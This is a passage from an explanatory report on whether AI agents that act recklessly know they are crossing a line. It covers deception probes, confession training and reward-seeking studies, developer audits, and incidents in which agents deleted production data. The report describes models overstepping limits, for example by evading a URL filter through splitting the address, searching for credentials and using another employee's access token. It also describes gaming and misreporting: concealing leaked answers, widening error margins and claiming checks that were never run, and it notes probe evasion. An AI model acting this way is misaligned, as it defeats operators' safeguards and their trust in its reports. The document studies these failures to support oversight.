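For a new question, the method gives each option the score x · w, which is high when the option's activations resemble the pattern. It picks the highest-scoring option as the one the model recognises. On the main test model, ten questions were enough to find a useful pattern.

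Dingeto instructed eight open models to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 70% to 87%, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions the models could not answer, it scored 28% to 40%. It also reached 93% and 90% on two models that other researchers had modified to hide or lose access to what they knew.

When Dingeto applied "unlearning", a procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 85% to 39%, close to the level for unknown questions. The pattern also seems to influence which answer the model chooses. Adding it to the activations at a wrong option made the main test model choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random patterns.

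These accuracies are for questions that the researcher already knew the model could answer. An overseer who sees a wrong answer has the harder task of working out whether the model is hiding the right one or does not know it. On a model that Dingeto trained to hide what it knew, the method's AUROC for this distinction was 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a method that used only outward behaviour. On the two models from other researchers, outward behaviour did about as well as activations, because the models' false answers were hesitant.

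When a model was trained to evade the test, its readings fell to the level for questions whose answers it did not know, although it could still give the right answers when prompted with a trigger. A reckless agent does not plan to evade a probe, but developers could accidentally train it to do so by penalising it whenever a probe flagged it.

The test has a further weakness for agents, because it shows only what a model recognises when someone presents it with possible answers. Suppose the operators ask the grid agent about the worn line and offer the answers "it will hold" and "it will burn out". A strong reaction to the second would show that the agent can recognise the danger once someone names it, but not that it had considered the danger before acting. The test may therefore fail to distinguish case 1 (knows and does not report) from case 4 (never considers the harm).

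### What the reported accuracies are worth

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that establishing how well a deception detector works requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and that researchers lack such examples. They focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome.

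One difficulty is that a model may be playing a part. In one MASK case, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with something like a scene from a novel, describing its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, and assured the President that everything was secure. This would count as a lie under MASK, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real.

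Smith and colleagues also asked several models whether such prompts were likely to appear in real use. The Gemini models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have made the models suspicious.

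A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They suggest that Gemini had changed its belief about its identity, in which case its answers were false but honest. This possibility undermines any test that measures a belief in one setting and assumes that the model still holds it in another.

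Finally, a false answer may be a trained reflex. Smith and colleagues compare this to an opossum that plays dead without reasoning about what a predator will think. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may not be trying to mislead her. A detector that works on such a model might not work on one that plans to deceive.

This last difficulty matters less for recklessness, because the line burns out even if the grid agent leaves out the danger by reflex. Smith and colleagues consider the broader goal of detecting any statement that a model believes to be false, whatever the model's intent. They think such statements would be easier to produce for tests, but researchers would still have to establish what the model believed.

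The critique limits what we can conclude from the detectors' accuracies, though it doesn't show that the detectors fail. Most of Dingeto's results come from models instructed or trained to give wrong answers. Casademunt and colleagues labelled answers by comparing them with outside facts, so an honest mistake could count as untruthful. Neither study measured how often a detector would flag an agent that left out a danger nobody had told it to hide.

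Even a detector that kept its accuracy in real use would raise mostly false alarms if dishonest reports were rare. When Qwen3-32B judged answers as if another model had written them, it caught 81% of the untruthful ones and wrongly flagged 8% of the truthful ones. If one in a thousand of an agent's reports were dishonest, only about one in a hundred alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct. Operators could still use it to choose which reports to examine more closely, but they could not rely on it alone to decide when to stop the agent.

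### Training models to admit what they did

Developers can also try to make the model itself more honest. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described training a model to follow its answer with a "confession", an account of how well it followed its instructions. The confession is rewarded only for honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that took a shortcut can admit it without losing that reward. This removes the conflict that arises when an agent could lose the reward for finishing its task by reporting a risk.

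Joglekar and colleagues trained GPT-5 Thinking this way. When the model lied or left out shortcomings in its main answer, it often admitted this in its confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The method relies on admitting a fault being the easiest way to earn the reward. This is plausible when the judge can check what the model did, but otherwise a convincing false confession might earn just as much, which is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A confession also comes after the answer, so if an action is irreversible, developers would have to ask for the confession after the agent has a plan but before it acts.

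Anthropic has tested how readily its models admit to having seen leaked answers. It had them solve problems on its internal systems, where the answers were easy to come across by accident. When a follow-up message asked whether they had seen leaked information, the models that had seen it said so in the vast majority of cases. They were less open when they weren't asked. Only Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5 reported leaks without being instructed to, and Mythos 5 failed to report them about 25% of the time even when instructed.

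When the use of leaked information was called "cheating", every Claude model became less likely to mention that use in its final explanation. This suggests that stating limits more firmly may not make agents more open. In a later test, Anthropic left the solutions to coding tasks among the files. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without saying so 70% of the time. If a model volunteers little but hides nothing when asked, operators can learn a good deal by asking routinely.

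### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning may push models in the opposite direction from honesty training. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

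This is the closest experimental counterpart to the human simulator. In theory, an evaluator who is always right rewards the simulator and an honest reporter equally, but in this run training moved the model towards what the grader wanted. Developers therefore have some reason to expect that an agent trained for longer on approved status messages would write what the approver wants to read.

However, the experiment tested whose wishes the model followed, not whether it reported its beliefs. It also used only one model, and the safety training that developers normally add might counteract the effect.

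### Whether honesty training carries over

Developers cannot train an agent on every situation in which it might hide something, so honesty learned in some situations has to carry over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic used older Claude models to study how alignment training in general carries over to new situations. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

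Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the score on that test but not on separate audits. Developers who stage reckless acts and reward an agent for reporting them may therefore teach it to report dangers only in staged scenes. The agent might report dangers more reliably elsewhere if its training also covered why operators need to know about them, although Kutasov and colleagues did not test reports of harm.

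Casademunt and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a censored model, on examples of honesty unrelated to Chinese politics. Over ten answers to each sensitive question, the share of facts it got right rose from 26% to 73%. But training on ordinary chat data also made its answers more truthful, so part of the gain may have come from weakening the censorship rather than making the model more honest.

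The same kind of training had mixed effects on confessions. When the researchers asked directly about inaccuracies in the last answer, balanced accuracy rose from 34% to 63% for this model but fell from 75% to 61% for Qwen3-32B, which began to confess to inaccuracies in more than half of its truthful answers. Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

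### From facts to harmful actions

Most of these tests ask about something with a settled answer, such as a poverty rate or what happened in 1989, which a model can already have learned. But an agent has to predict from its situation whether an action will do harm. The grid agent may have read that a line is overdue for maintenance without inferring that tonight's load will burn it out. Even a perfect test of whether the agent knew about the overdue maintenance would not show that it knew of the harm.

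The tests on agents come closer, but they concern what has already happened. In one, Anthropic gave models the record of a coding task with clear signs of failure, such as failed checks, and asked them to summarise the work. Earlier Claude models failed to tell the user about the problems more than half the time, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 left them out much less often. The record gave these models clear evidence of failure, but an agent about to do damage may have only scattered clues.

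Researchers must also establish that the agent held the belief before it acted. Asking it afterward may not show this, because the question itself can prompt the thought. Reading the agent's activations as it acts avoids this problem, but researchers still have to interpret them correctly.

Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study than chat models because their actions can contradict their words. Suppose the grid agent books a repair crew for the worn line, sends the full load through it, and tells the operators that the routing is normal. Unless such bookings are routine, the agent probably expected the line to fail.

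## Developers' tests of whether reckless agents know they are crossing a line

The most direct evidence on whether reckless agents know what they are doing comes from Anthropic, which has read its own models' activations as they took reckless actions. In many of the published examples, the activations suggest that the model recognised its action as forbidden or unsafe, while in others the model seems to have believed it had permission. Anthropic picked most of these examples because they looked worrying, and it has not published how often each kind occurs.

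### How often the models act destructively

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by starting it partway through a task that was hard to finish without side effects. The model was under time pressure and could not ask anyone for guidance. A second model simulated the results of its commands, so no real system was at risk. Mythos Preview took a destructive action, such as disrupting other users, in 0.3% of runs. In another 0.5%, it gave up before looking properly for a safe solution. Older models and an early version of Mythos Preview did worse on both measures.

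In another test, Anthropic took records of real internal coding sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or ending jobs. It cut each record off just before the act and let a model choose the next step. The models acted destructively less than half the time. A model can therefore handle a situation safely on one run and do damage on the next, so one safe run is weak evidence of how an agent will behave.

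In June, Anthropic ran a longer version of this test that gave each model up to eight steps. Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview were about equally likely to act destructively, and both were more likely to do so than Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5's destructive acts also tended to have wider effects, for example by changing a shared database instead of local code. Anthropic flagged such behaviour in only 1–2% of sessions.

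For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied on an automated audit. One model acts out about 1,600 scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the results. Opus 5 did significantly better than earlier models on reckless use of tools, meaning consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to undo. But it ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. If the same pattern held on the power grid, the agent would be less likely to try a drastic fix nobody asked for, but no less likely to break the operators' standing rule about loading lines.

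All these figures are for one company's models. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute compared Mythos 5 with other developers' models on six measures of behaviour. Anthropic published the comparison in June, but none of the six measures was specific to reckless actions.

### Signs that a model recognised the violation

In its April work, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate "features". Researchers label each feature, for example as "security bypass", by looking at the text that activates it most. Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in ordinary words, and calls this tool an activation verbaliser.

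By June, Anthropic was monitoring more widely. For most of the later stage of Mythos 5's training, it ran probes for dishonesty and other concerns on every transcript. Claude-based software grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most concerning ones. A Claude-based investigator also used a newer verbaliser to look for mismatches between the model's activations and its written reasoning. Anthropic published two worked examples in which Mythos 5 seemed to know that it was misbehaving, but did not publish a count of how often this happened.

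In one case, Mythos 5 needed figures from a web address, but its instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected its first attempt. It wrote in its reasoning that the next step was to check whether the network was reachable. It then wrote a command that split the address into pieces, which kept the filter from recognising it. The verbaliser described the activations as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". The command alone is strong evidence that the model was deliberately evading the filter, since there is little other reason to write an address in pieces, and the activations support the same conclusion.

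In the other example, Mythos 5 received a question about an image that was not there. It described the image in detail, while the verbaliser repeatedly described the model as making things up. The activations matter more here because the reply contained no sign that the model knew it was doing so. If this reading is right, this is case 1 (the model knows and does not report), though inventing an image is a much milder fault than burning out a power line.

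The evidence from Mythos Preview is more mixed. A user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials for signing and said so. When the user replied that it had done this before, it searched the system for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. Features linked to security risks and unsafe code were active during the search. Anthropic concluded that the model registered that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. This is closer to case 2, in which the model has doubts and does not voice them.

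In a few episodes, early versions of Mythos Preview also hid what they had done. One had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it wrote a search that was too broad and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so Anthropic judged that part to be an accident. Once the answer appeared, features linked to cheating became strongly active. The model submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error to look less suspicious.

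Reading the activations at each step distinguished the accident from the concealment, and asking about it afterwards might not have. The episode is also a problem for calibration, because the model overstated its uncertainty to hide what it knew.

Models sometimes write down their misgivings and carry on, so developers can see them without reading activations. In one audit, a security rule stopped Mythos 5 from using a tool for submitting code changes. The model found another employee's access token, wrote in its reasoning that using the token was "ethically questionable", and used it. Anthropic also reports tests by Andon Labs, which runs simulated vending-machine businesses. In those tests, Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, described price-fixing as unethical and illegal before pursuing it. But it often reasoned that its actions in a simulation could not cause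 real harm, so it knew it was breaking a rule but did not believe that anyone would suffer.

### Signs that a model believed it had permission

Other episodes look more like mistakes about permission. A safety filter stopped an early version of Mythos Preview from writing a script that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the filter was right, then wrote the script so that the user could add the dangerous setting later. Features linked to evasion and secrecy were active as it did this, yet the verbaliser described the workaround as legitimate and required by the task. Anthropic takes this to mean the model registered that it was getting round a check, but not that this was wrong. When the filter caught the workaround too, the model stopped and wrote a clean script.

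An early version of Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database, but a policy blocked the deletion. In its reasoning, the model considered handing the job back to the user but chose a workaround. Just before the model acted, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model mistakenly believed the user had already approved the deletion. The main themes in Anthropic's findings from worrying Opus 5 transcripts included awareness that an action was destructive or out of scope, and false belief that the user had consented.

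A model's written reasoning sometimes shows how it reaches such a belief. In an audit, Opus 5 received a reminder that it needed the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting data. It quoted the reminder, decided that the user's earlier request to clean up the batch counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. Mythos 5 once changed an experiment after inventing a message in which the user confirmed the change.

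In these episodes the model probably knew what its action would do but was wrong about whether anyone had approved it. The five cases do not cover this mistake, because they classify agents by their beliefs about harm. Operators would learn more by asking what the action will do than by asking whether it is authorised. An honest agent will tell them that a command will delete the rows, and they can then stop it. But it will also tell them that the deletion is authorised, because it believes so. An ordinary program that checks the record for an approval would be more reliable than the agent's own view of its permissions.

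### How far to trust the readings

A feature's label may not describe what the model believes. During training, Mythos Preview had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without a tool for doing so. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. While it considered this, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active, although the user had wanted the files gone. The feature may have been active because the model was working around an apparent restriction. If a similar feature became active as the grid agent loaded the worn line, it might show that the agent knew it was breaking the operators' rule, but not that it expected the line to burn out.

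Altering a feature gives stronger evidence than observing that it was active, because it shows whether the feature affects behaviour. In the search for credentials, strongly amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature made Mythos Preview stop and decline to continue. Suppressing it also prevented the search, because the model kept to ordinary methods and did not consider searching. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the risky action and a warning against it. In some other settings, moderately amplifying such a feature made misbehaviour more common, and only stronger amplification reduced it. Features linked to danger therefore affect behaviour, but an overseer who sees one active cannot tell from that alone whether the model will go ahead or hold back.

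Verbalisers can also invent details. In one transcript, Mythos 5 was supposed to search a collection of papers exhaustively but stopped after a single step. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned a budget that was almost used up, although a counter showed the model had 2.43 million tokens (units of text) left. Anthropic thinks the model mistakenly associated its situation with running out, but the verbaliser could also have been wrong. Anthropic warns that these descriptions show what concepts a model associates with its situation, but do not establish that it is reasoning about or acting on them.

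The way Anthropic chose its examples also limits what they show about how often reckless agents know they are crossing a line. Suppose a model takes 1,000 reckless actions and recognises the violation in 50 of them. Probes for dishonesty would tend to pick out those 50, and an investigator looking for mismatches between the model's activations and its words would find more mismatches there than in the other 950. Readers of the published examples might then conclude that reckless agents usually know what they are doing, even though this model didn't recognise the violation in 95% of its actions.

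The summary of Anthropic's June card says the company's analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware, while taking reckless actions, that they are transgressive. But the detailed findings say this happened "in some cases", and the examples support only this narrower claim.

A better study would choose destructive acts by their effects alone and read the activations for every one. It would also read the activations for similar harmless acts, to see how often the method raises a false alarm. Anthropic did part of this with sessions it cut off before a destructive act. It compared the steps before destructive actions with the steps before the model paused to think in otherwise similar transcripts. But it measured features of emotion and personality, and did not report how often the model was aware that it was crossing a line.

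Until such a study exists, the readings are better for choosing which transcripts people should review than for deciding whether an agent may proceed. Anthropic used its probes to choose transcripts for review during Mythos 5's training.

### Five failures in ordinary work

Anthropic's records of everyday use are less dramatic but give a better idea of how often problems occur. Anthropic examined 886 staff uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, had Claude pick out clear problems, grouped similar ones, and described one example from each of five groups. The table matches these examples to the five cases, counting a false report as a harm if the user would rely on it.

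| What Mythos 5 did | Uses with a similar fault | Nearest case | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a software release as healthy after checking for only one kind of error | 41 | 3 (wrongly confident) or 4 (never considers the harm) | Whether it thought about other errors |
| Said it had verified a workflow end to end when it had never run it | 16 | 1 (knows and does not report) or 3 | Whether it recognised that the claim was false |
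| Tried to credit its code to a person, so that the code would need one approval instead of two | 9 | 5 (knows, is open about it and acts anyway) | Whether it saw any harm in avoiding the second review |
| Used a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting | 4 | 2 (has doubts and does not voice them) or 5 | Whether it would have told the user about the risk |
| Reported a security flaw on the basis of a test it had not run | 3 | 1 or 3 | Whether it believed the flaw was real |

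The clearest evidence of awareness is in the meeting example. The model noticed that the user was in a call, wrote that it should not take over the browser, and used the tool anyway. It later remembered that its notes described a safer tool, which worked in a single run. In the approval example, it knew the rule well enough to devise a way around it. When a permission check blocked the attempt, it told the user that the step was theirs to carry out.

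In the other three examples, it is harder to tell whether the model knew it was crossing a line. Its activity log shows that it never ran the workflow, but not whether it was aware of this when it wrote that it had verified everything. It admitted its errors after the user found them, and in the security example it called its own wording dishonest. But these admissions don't establish what it was aware of earlier, because being questioned could have prompted the thought.

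In everyday work, the model more often stated things it had not checked (57 uses, across two groups) than worked around a block (9 uses). Better calibration could reduce unchecked claims, and so could requiring the model to run a check before reporting its result. But a workaround that defeats a safeguard may do more damage than many careless status reports.

### Ignoring a mistake and missing it

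Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no bright line" between a model ignoring a mistake and missing it. It expects ignoring mistakes to become more likely as models get better at spotting them, so it treats failures of diligence as potential alignment failures.

A calculation supports this expectation. Suppose two models each review work containing 1,000 flaws, and each reports 90% of the flaws it notices. The weaker model notices 500 of the 1,000.

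| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws noticed | 500 | 950 |
| Noticed and reported | 450 | 855 |
| Noticed and ignored | 50 | 95 |
| Missed | 500 | 50 |
| Share of unreported flaws that the model had noticed | 9% | 66% |

The stronger model left far fewer flaws unreported, but it had noticed most of those it didn't report. If models' ability to spot errors improves faster than their honesty, methods that bring out hidden knowledge could address a growing share of the remaining failures.

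The calculation assumes that a model either notices an error or doesn't, but a model may register that something looks odd without working out that it is an error. The calculation also assumes that the model looks at the flaw. An agent that never opens the maintenance log will not notice that a line is overdue, however good it is at spotting errors.

How developers distinguish mistakes from misalignment can affect their estimates of risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview leaves "honest mistakes" out of the threats it assesses, but includes harm a model causes as a side effect of a misaligned action. Treating unclear failures as potentially misaligned is safer for such an estimate, but less helpful for choosing a remedy, because honesty training does little for a model that did not recognize the problem.

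Some records do show that a model had noticed. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's training and found a surprising number in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In one, Opus 5 could not work out a visual puzzle and chose the answer that seemed typical of such problems. It then told the user that only this option fitted the pattern on the faces of the cube, describing an analysis it had never done. This is case 2, and the evidence is the model's written reasoning, so no one had to interpret activations. However, most of the examples involved mathematics, and Anthropic did not report how often this happened.

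The tests on leaked answers also remove some of the doubt, because they count only episodes in which the leaked information appeared in the model's context. Mythos 5 failed to report the leak in about a quarter of these episodes even when instructed to, and lack of exposure to the information can't explain its failures.

Mythos 5 was more open about failures in its work. For the test in which models summarised failed coding tasks, Anthropic chose records where the model that did the work had misled the user. Mythos 5 left out the failures only slightly more often than Opus 4.8. In another test, the models analysed data using code with planted flaws. Both models found every flaw, but Mythos 5 was more likely to describe one as a deliberate choice. When a script counted people of unknown age as zero years old, Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and said so. Mythos 5 kept the zeros, called them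 a convention, and mentioned that they lowered the averages, but so mildly that a hurried reader could miss the warning.

A model that is more open about crossing a line may still cross it. An early version of Mythos Preview gave itself access to files it had no permission to edit, using code that erased itself afterwards, and its activations suggested that it was trying to avoid detection. Mythos 5 later did something similar during a test. It concluded that a reasonable operator would prefer a transparent workaround to a failed task, labelled the code clearly, and described it in its final message. This was more honest, but the user learned of the workaround only after the model had set it up.

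### Checking before acting

In sessions that Anthropic cut off before a destructive act, an early version of Mythos Preview was less likely to do damage if it wrote out its reasoning first. Steering its activations towards traits such as caution produced more reasoning and fewer destructive acts. Steering them towards calm, positive emotions had the opposite effect. Anthropic thinks that reasoning makes the risks more prominent to the model.

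These results suggest that some destructive acts happen when a model has the relevant information but does not use it, a situation somewhere between cases 2 and 4. If so, requiring an agent to estimate the harm before each risky action might prevent damage even if nobody reads the estimate.

Two of Anthropic's tests use a command-line tool that the model has not seen in training to compare how confident the model says it is with how carefully it acts. When Mythos 5 had no way to look up the right command, it said every time that it did not know. When a user quoted a colleague's slightly wrong example and the model could check it, Mythos 5 tended to run the command first and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to read the documentation first. Correcting an error afterwards is often fine in software, but a grid agent cannot do this once a line has burned out.

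Mythos 5 was also more inclined than other recent models to answer when it should have stopped. When a prompt referred to something missing, such as a file that nobody had attached, it avoided inventing the missing material 82% of the time, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 94% for Mythos Preview. In another test, Anthropic gave the models impossible computer tasks, such as forwarding an email that did not exist. Mythos 5 was slightly more likely than Opus 4.8 or Mythos Preview to produce a result anyway, for example by writing the missing email itself and sending it. Instructions discouraging this behaviour reduced it.

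Opus 5 did better on tests of whether it checks before acting. It got nearly full marks for reading the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. In another test, models saw misleading evidence that a healthy computer should be taken out of service, and Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time. However, the right choice was always to leave the computer alone, so a model that never acted would also have scored perfectly. Anthropic notes that the older Opus 4.7 beat Mythos 5 because it was more hesitant, not because it investigated more thoroughly. The test would need to include some faulty computers to show whether a model can tell when action is justified.

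These scores also fit poorly with users' reports about Opus 5. Anthropic's staff and outside testers both complained that the model made overconfident claims and later retracted them. A model can evidently score perfectly on a short test of caution and still be overconfident in long sessions. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review a draft of the findings, and the review concluded that the draft understated this problem. Anthropic revised the draft and plans to develop new measures of overconfidence.

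### Training that rewards pushing through

A model can recognise that an action is off limits and still continue. In the search for credentials, features linked to persisting after failure and trying another approach were active alongside the signs of risk. Anthropic speculates that the model's drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the danger. If so, such acts stem more from the model's priorities than from missing knowledge.

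Training seems to contribute to those priorities. Anthropic compared how Mythos Preview and its base model, the version from before the later stages of training, continued from points just before various kinds of misbehaviour. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most after the later training, while destructive actions and concealment fell modestly. Anthropic traced some of the unwanted behaviour to training data that specifically rewarded it.

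Anthropic found a clearer example while training Claude Mythos 5.1. Some of the simulated computer tasks rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and it carried this habit into other situations. An audit found that about half of the computer-use tasks rewarded some kind of cheating or made it possible. Earlier models had not been able to find these loopholes, and nobody had checked again with a more capable one. Anthropic removed the tasks until it could fix them and added others that discourage cheating.

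If training has rewarded an agent for getting around blocks, an accurate report of what it is doing will not change that habit. A developer who reads the report can still stop the action and use the report to find the training task that taught the habit.

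## Incident reports from agents in use

Between April and November 2026, several users reported that an AI agent had deleted their data during routine work. The four incidents with the fullest accounts look most like cases 3 and 4, in which the agent misjudges what its command will destroy or never thinks about it. None shows an agent that knew of the harm and hid it, but the accounts include almost nothing the agents wrote before acting, and people are less likely to learn of a harm that an agent hides.

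### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that those companies rely on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours later.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When some login credentials did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and Crane did not know that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, which Railway's system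 carried out without asking for confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and that it had not checked whether the live system used the same volume or read Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover storage volumes, but an agent with common sense would have applied it to them.

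If the agent's explanation is accurate, this is case 3 (wrongly confident). But "guessed" could also describe an agent that had doubts and went ahead (case 2), or one that never considered the live system (case 4). Crane published the command and the later explanation, but not what the agent wrote between finding the mismatch and sending the command, which might show whether this was case 2, 3 or 4.

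Crane could have prevented the loss without knowing any of this. If the agent had paused to report that it was about to use a token it had found to delete a storage volume, Crane would presumably have stopped it, even if the agent had also said the deletion was safe.

Crane restored the service from a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Railway later recovered all the data, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

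### A live database used as a scratch copy

In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent was helping to rework the site's comparison pages. Antipov retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure by emptying and rebuilding a temporary "shadow" database. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address for the shadow database, so Prisma wiped all 22 live tables, including the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. It then rebuilt the database from an outdated plan that left out two tables.

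The agent may have believed that the address belonged to a disposable database (case 3). Or it may not have considered that the command would empty anything (case 4), as the name "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison. Telling these cases apart would require the agent's reasoning from just before it ran the command, especially any mention of what a shadow database is for.

Minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was to blame. Abdelwahab thinks agents tend to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making things worse. This one changed course as soon as it noticed the damage, which is some evidence that it had not expected any. The developer recovered much of the data from backups and other sources but had to rebuild the site.

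### Files deleted through a link

The evidence for the September incident is weaker. It comes from a Reddit post that its writer has since deleted, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and nobody has independently verified the account. The developer said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes the instruction the agent had received: "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

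The French-language report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* attributes the loss of files to a cleanup script, written by the agent, that failed to recognise certain Windows links. These links make a folder stored in one place appear inside another, so a script that deletes everything in a test copy can follow a link out of the copy and delete the original files too. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, which the developer could otherwise have used to restore the files.

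The agent was apparently trying to delete only temporary material, so it does not seem to have ignored the instruction. Case 4 is the most likely classification, because a programmer who had thought of the links would normally have made the script skip them. The script is useful evidence from before the act, and this is the only incident where the agent is known to have left any. If the script contained a faulty check for links, the incident is case 3, because the agent had considered the danger and wrongly thought it had dealt with it.

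Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a similar confusion, in which an agent mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. In another incident, Claude deleted a 700-gigabyte home directory while a developer was testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes this to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. In both incidents, the command apparently acted on the wrong target.

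### A professor's lecture notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in November to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. Baude came back from lunch to find a message in which Claude admitted the error, according to *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, a report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва. He recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions.

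Cross notes that Baude has not disclosed which model he used or how it reached his files. The deletion could have come from a misread instruction, a fault in the software that handles files, or a command that targeted the wrong files. An agent asked to renumber pages has no obvious reason to delete a syllabus on purpose, so case 3 or case 4 is more likely than the others. There is too little evidence to choose between those two. The exact commands, and whatever Claude wrote before running them, would show whether it meant to delete anything and which files it thought it was deleting.

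### The Swedish television series

One widely reported incident may not have involved an AI agent. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. The newspaper's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Gil (2026) points out in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* that these sources were unnamed.

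*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, a backup had failed and no AI was involved. Priestley adds that the raw footage survives. The show has to be edited again and will not air until 2027.

TV4's explanation is more credible than the original one because it comes from a named organisation that investigated its own loss. A server log that records which account sent the deletion command would settle which explanation is correct. Until someone produces evidence that an agent was involved, the incident does not belong under any of the five cases.

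The first version of the story spread anyway. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claim disputed on the day it appeared. A day later, Prada (2026) gave TV4's explanation under the headline of *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* but wrote in the article itself that an AI agent had deleted the season.

### What an apology shows

The agents' apologies attracted much of the attention. Crane called the PocketOS agent's explanation a confession and took it as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude's agent wrote, "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

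By the time an agent apologizes, it can work out what went wrong from its instructions, its own command and the user's complaint. The PocketOS agent quoted a rule afterwards, which shows that the rule was in its instructions, but not that the rule played any part in its reasoning when it sent the command.

An apology changes the probability that the agent knew only if agents that knew and agents that didn't know apologise at different rates:

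odds that it knew, after the apology = odds before × P(apology if it knew) / P(apology if it did not know).

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent knew of the harm, and that agents apologise 95% of the time whether or not they knew. An apology then leaves the chance at 10%. If agents that knew are somewhat less open and apologise only 70% of the time, while the others still apologise 95% of the time, an apology lowers the chance to about 8%.

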